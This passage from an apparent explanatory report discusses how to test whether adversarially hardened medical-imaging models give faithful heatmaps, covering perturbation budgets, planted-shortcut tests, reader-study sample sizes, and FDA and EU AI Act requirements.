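Developers can credit hardening with a better explanation map only if they train the hardened and standard models with the same architecture, on the same scans, and with the same split between training and test patients. Najafi and colleagues compared networks with different architectures, and took their hardened ones from RobustBench, a public ranking based on everyday photographs. The network that best resisted attacks on fracture X-rays ranked only sixth there, so developers need to measure robustness on the scans they care about.

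Akter and colleagues used the same architecture and data splits for every model, and kept all the slices from each patient together so that no patient appeared in both the training and test sets. Developers should train each version with several random seeds, because the seed alone can change a heatmap. If the heatmaps of hardened and standard models differ no more than those of two standard models trained with different seeds, the developer has no grounds to advertise better explanations.

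Developers should also write down the threat and use it to choose the perturbation budget before they look at any heatmaps. If the threat is someone altering files on the hospital network, the budget should cover the largest change that radiologists fail to notice, which a small viewing test can estimate. If the threat is ordinary variation, developers can scan a test object repeatedly to measure how much pixel values drift.

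The budget then has to be small enough for the model to detect the disease. If the faintest lesion that matters is six grey levels brighter than its surroundings, a fully resistant model can use that difference only if the budget is below 3/255. If the threat requires a larger budget, the hospital would do better to protect the files, for example with a digital signature that the scanner adds and the diagnostic software checks.

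The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates diagnostic software as a medical device. In its draft guidance for manufacturers, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), the FDA suggests adversarial training and strict checks on incoming data as defences against altered inputs. It also asks manufacturers to explain how they manage any resulting loss of accuracy.

Developers should test the model with stronger attacks than they used in training and include attacks that change the heatmap but not the diagnosis. If accuracy collapses under the stronger attacks, they should retrain the model or stop describing it as hardened.

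### Explaining the deployed model

Some hardened systems have more than one path to a diagnosis, such as those that use dual batch normalisation or average two models. The heatmap has to explain the path that produced the diagnosis on the screen.

Testers can check whether a gradient map describes the deployed model by making certain pixels very slightly brighter and comparing the change in score with the change the raw, signed gradient predicts. If the gradient predicts a rise of 0.020 and the score on the clinician's screen rises by 0.019, the map probably describes the deployed model. If the score rises by only 0.002, the map may come from a different path, or the change may have been too large for the gradient to predict. Testers should then try a smaller change. If the mismatch remains, the developer should recompute the maps from the deployed path before running any other test. For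 a smoothed model, testers must use the same noise patterns before and after the change, because fresh noise could hide such a small effect.

Retraining can change a model's heatmaps without changing its accuracy, so each new release needs its own tests, even if an earlier version passed. In its draft, the FDA asks manufacturers to report any differences between the model version they tested and the one they release, and to assess how those differences might affect safety and effectiveness.

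### Accuracy by disease and patient group

A better explanation map cannot make up for diseases that the model no longer detects. Hardening may reduce detection most where signs are faint, so developers should compare the hardened and original models' detection rates separately for each disease, and for early and advanced cases.

The FDA draft recommends analysing results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease characteristics, hospital and equipment, and suggests that data from at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. But it does not call for enough patients to draw firm conclusions about a group unless the manufacturer makes a specific claim about that group. A hardened model could therefore lose accuracy in a small group without anyone noticing. Estimating a detection rate of about 90% to within five percentage points takes roughly 140 patients with the disease.

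Models that can abstain need an extra check, because abstaining on hard cases makes them appear more accurate. The FDA draft describes two hypothetical skin-disease apps that share the same diagnostic model. The app that rejects more photographs as poor quality appears more accurate, because some of the rejected photographs were just difficult. Similarly, if a smoothed model abstains on 10 hard scans out of 100 and gets 83 of the other 90 right, its accuracy is 92% on the scans it answered but 83% if abstentions count as errors. The draft recommends a worst-case calculation of this kind.

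If accuracy falls for a group, the developer can lower the budget, add training scans from that group or exclude the group from the intended use. A warning label may not be enough, since the FDA cautions in its draft that disclosing a significant clinical risk may not adequately control it. Lower accuracy also reduces the value of the heatmaps. If the model is right on only 70% of early cases, a convincing map with a ratio of 3 raises the chance that the model is right to 88%, not 96%.

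### Separate scores for each property

Akter and colleagues recommend reporting three results separately: the property that the training tried to improve, how much the map overlaps the disease, and how much the model relies on the highlighted region. They did not measure the first in their own experiment, where they checked whether the maps followed a flipped image only by looking at selected examples. For a hardened model, developers should measure resistance to attack first, then localisation, faithfulness and stability.

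Faithfulness can also differ between diseases, and an overall score can hide this. In Akter and colleagues' study, the deletion score, where lower is better, got worse overall but improved from 0.69 to 0.41 for meningioma, one of the three tumour types. The meningioma scores varied widely between groups of patients, so the improvement is uncertain.

Each faithfulness score also needs a random ranking on the same model for comparison.

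| Result | Likely meaning | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Good localisation, poor faithfulness | The map marks the disease, but the model uses something else | Withhold the map and look for a shortcut |
| Poor localisation, good faithfulness | The model uses something outside the marked region | Ask specialists what it is, and retrain the model if it is a shortcut |
| Both good, poor stability | A nearly identical scan could get a different map | Try another heatmap method and repeat all the tests |
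| Faithfulness no better than random | Either the map or the test is uninformative | Remove pixels in another way before rejecting the map |

### Planting a shortcut

With an ordinary scan, nobody knows in advance exactly what the model uses, so it is hard to tell whether a map is correct. Developers can avoid this problem by planting a shortcut themselves.

1. Add a small bright square to one corner of 90% of the diseased training scans and 10% of the healthy ones.
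2. Train a standard model and a hardened model of the same design on these scans.
3. Add the square to healthy test scans and record how much the disease score rises.
4. Compute heatmaps for the same scans and measure how much of each map's weight falls on the square.
5. Train control models on scans where the square is equally common in both groups. Show clinicians maps from all the models, and ask which models rely on something other than the disease.

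Step 3 shows whether the model has learned the shortcut. If the score hardly changes, the model probably ignores the square, and a map that leaves it dark is correct. But if the square raises the average score on healthy scans from 0.10 to 0.80 and the map gives it only 2% of the total weight, the map has missed the main reason for the diagnosis. The developer should then try other heatmap methods. If none of them highlights the square, the hospital cannot rely on heatmaps to expose shortcuts and will need tests that alter the scans directly.

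Hardening with a budget of 4/255 should reduce a model's reliance on the square if it is six grey levels brighter than its surroundings, but may increase that reliance if it is 60 levels brighter. Testing both brightnesses would show whether hardening removes shortcuts or only replaces weak ones with strong ones.

A square in an empty corner is the easiest kind of shortcut to see, so developers should repeat the test with a square right beside the lesion, where a clinician might mistake the highlight for disease, and then with a slight change in contrast across every diseased scan. If a map reveals only the corner square, developers can trust it to show isolated objects but not other shortcuts.

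Clinicians may fail to identify the models that rely on the square even when the maps highlight it. If so, the developer could have engineers compare many patients' maps before release.

A map that passes these tests may still miss a shortcut nobody planted. Some datasets contain known shortcuts that developers can use as a harder test. With the brain MRI collection that Akter and colleagues used, developers could cover the tumour in each slice and check whether the model still classifies its type correctly. If it does, they can check whether the map for the uncovered slice highlighted the surrounding anatomy.

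### A reader study with enough wrong answers

A reader study compares clinicians' diagnoses with and without a device. The FDA draft describes such studies as the usual main evidence for software that helps clinicians interpret medical images. This comparison cannot isolate the effect of a heatmap, because clinicians who get the device see the prediction and the heatmap together. The study needs at least three arms: no AI, the prediction alone, and the prediction with its heatmap.

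A fourth arm could show the prediction with a sham heatmap, such as a plausible highlight from another patient's scan. If sham maps increase agreement with the model as much as real ones do, the real maps are probably persuading clinicians rather than helping them check the answer. Using archived scans would avoid any risk to patients.

The main outcome should be the share of wrong model answers that clinicians follow. If this share is $w_1$ with the prediction alone and $w_2$ with the heatmap, the number of readings of wrong answers needed in each arm is about

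$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[w_1(1-w_1)+w_2(1-w_2)\right]}{(w_1-w_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If clinicians follow 30% of wrong answers without the map, detecting a rise to 40% with it takes 7.85 × 0.45 / 0.01, or 354 readings per arm.

That figure assumes independent readings, but some clinicians defer to the model more than others. To allow for this, the researchers multiply $n$ by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of wrong answers each clinician sees and $\rho$ measures how similar one clinician's responses are to each other. If each clinician sees 12 wrong answers and $\rho$ = 0.1, the multiplier is 2.1.

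| Rise in wrong answers followed | Independent readings per arm | Readings per arm, adjusted | Clinicians per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% to 50% | 91 | 192 | 16 |
| 30% to 40% | 354 | 744 | 62 |
| 30% to 35% | 1,374 | 2,886 | 241 |

The value of $\rho$ is a guess, and a pilot study should estimate it. Fewer clinicians would be enough if each one worked in every arm, with gaps long enough for them to forget the scans. In Xu and colleagues' skin study, doctors saw roughly 380 wrong predictions, divided among several formats. By this standard, the study could have detected only a large effect of any one explanation.

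If the model is right 90% of the time, a clinician has to read 120 scans to see 12 wrong answers. Researchers can cut this to 40 by selecting scans so that 30% of the model's answers are wrong. But clinicians may notice the frequent errors and become warier than they would be at work. Weighting the results by the model's real accuracy corrects the average but does not remove this extra caution. Different clinicians should also see different wrong answers, because a dozen scans cannot represent all the ways a model fails.

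A heatmap fails this test if clinicians follow more of the model's wrong answers, even if their average accuracy improves. The developer could then hide the map by default, or have clinicians record their own diagnosis before seeing it, and repeat the study.

Finding no significant rise does not show that the map is safe. If the true share is 30% in both arms, ruling out a rise of more than five points takes about 1,319 independent readings per arm, or 231 clinicians under the same assumptions. Few developers are likely to run a study that large unless a regulator asks for it.

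### Do regulators require validated explanations?

As of December 2026, neither the FDA's AI guidance nor the EU AI Act expressly requires manufacturers to show that a heatmap is faithful or that it helps clinicians. A hospital that wants this evidence has to ask the manufacturer for it or run its own tests.

| Topic | FDA draft guidance | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Recommends testing foreseeable changes in input data | Article 15 requires an appropriate level of robustness and cybersecurity |
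| Transparency | Recommends explaining the output and any visualisations | Article 13 requires enough transparency for users to interpret the output |
| Human oversight | Recommends testing the clinician and device together where relevant | Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee and override the system |
| Validated explanations | Recommended | No express requirement |
| Status for medical devices | Draft and non-binding | High-risk duties start on 2 August 2028 |

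The FDA draft comes closer to requiring validation, but its recommendations are not binding. It warns that poorly designed or unvalidated visualisations could "significantly mislead users" and recommends that manufacturers test them. If users can switch heatmaps on and off, it also recommends that manufacturers describe how this might affect users' decisions. The draft does not mention faithfulness or specify a reader study with a prediction-only arm.

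In *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, Taylor (2026) reported in October that finalising this guidance was among the FDA's top priorities for the next 12 months. The guidance would not bind manufacturers even once it was final.

Some binding US rules may apply to heatmaps indirectly. Manufacturers must validate a device's design, and a heatmap on the screen is part of the device. An FDA reviewer could therefore reasonably ask for evidence about the heatmap, but this general requirement sets no standard for what a heatmap has to show.

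The FDA draft is also less demanding on adversarial attacks than the tests above. It lists malformed-input tests and penetration tests as the minimum for cybersecurity. These can find software faults and ways into a system, but they may not include a search for the worst perturbation within a stated limit.

A manufacturer cannot avoid FDA regulation by arguing that a clear heatmap lets doctors check the answer. US law exempts some decision-support software, and Mondaq's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" On Clinical Decision Support Software And Wearable Products* (2026) explains that the FDA considers whether clinicians can understand the basis of a recommendation. But exempt software must meet four criteria, and software that analyses medical images fails the first, according to Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026).

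#### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, addresses explanations mainly through documentation and oversight requirements. Under Article 13, the instructions for a high-risk system must describe, where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps explain its output. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to interpret its output correctly, with interpretation tools as one aid, and to stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. A manufacturer that relies on heatmaps to meet this requirement would have good reason to test them, but Article 14 does not prescribe such a test.

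Article 15 lists adversarial examples among the threats that a high-risk system's security measures must address where appropriate. Hardening is one possible measure, but the article does not prescribe a method or a perturbation budget.

These duties will not apply to medical devices until 2 August 2028. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the AI Act and took effect on 27 July 2026, set that date, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The European Parliament says the duties were delayed so that standards and support measures could be in place first. The duties will cover AI-based devices that need an assessment by an independent body under EU device law, according to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026).

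These duties will generally not apply to devices on the market by the start date unless their design later changes significantly. Replacing a standard model with a hardened one might count as a significant change. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate rule.

The duties could still narrow for medical devices. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where device law already gives equal or better protection, so that the overlapping AI Act requirements need not apply. A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would make device law the main framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026).
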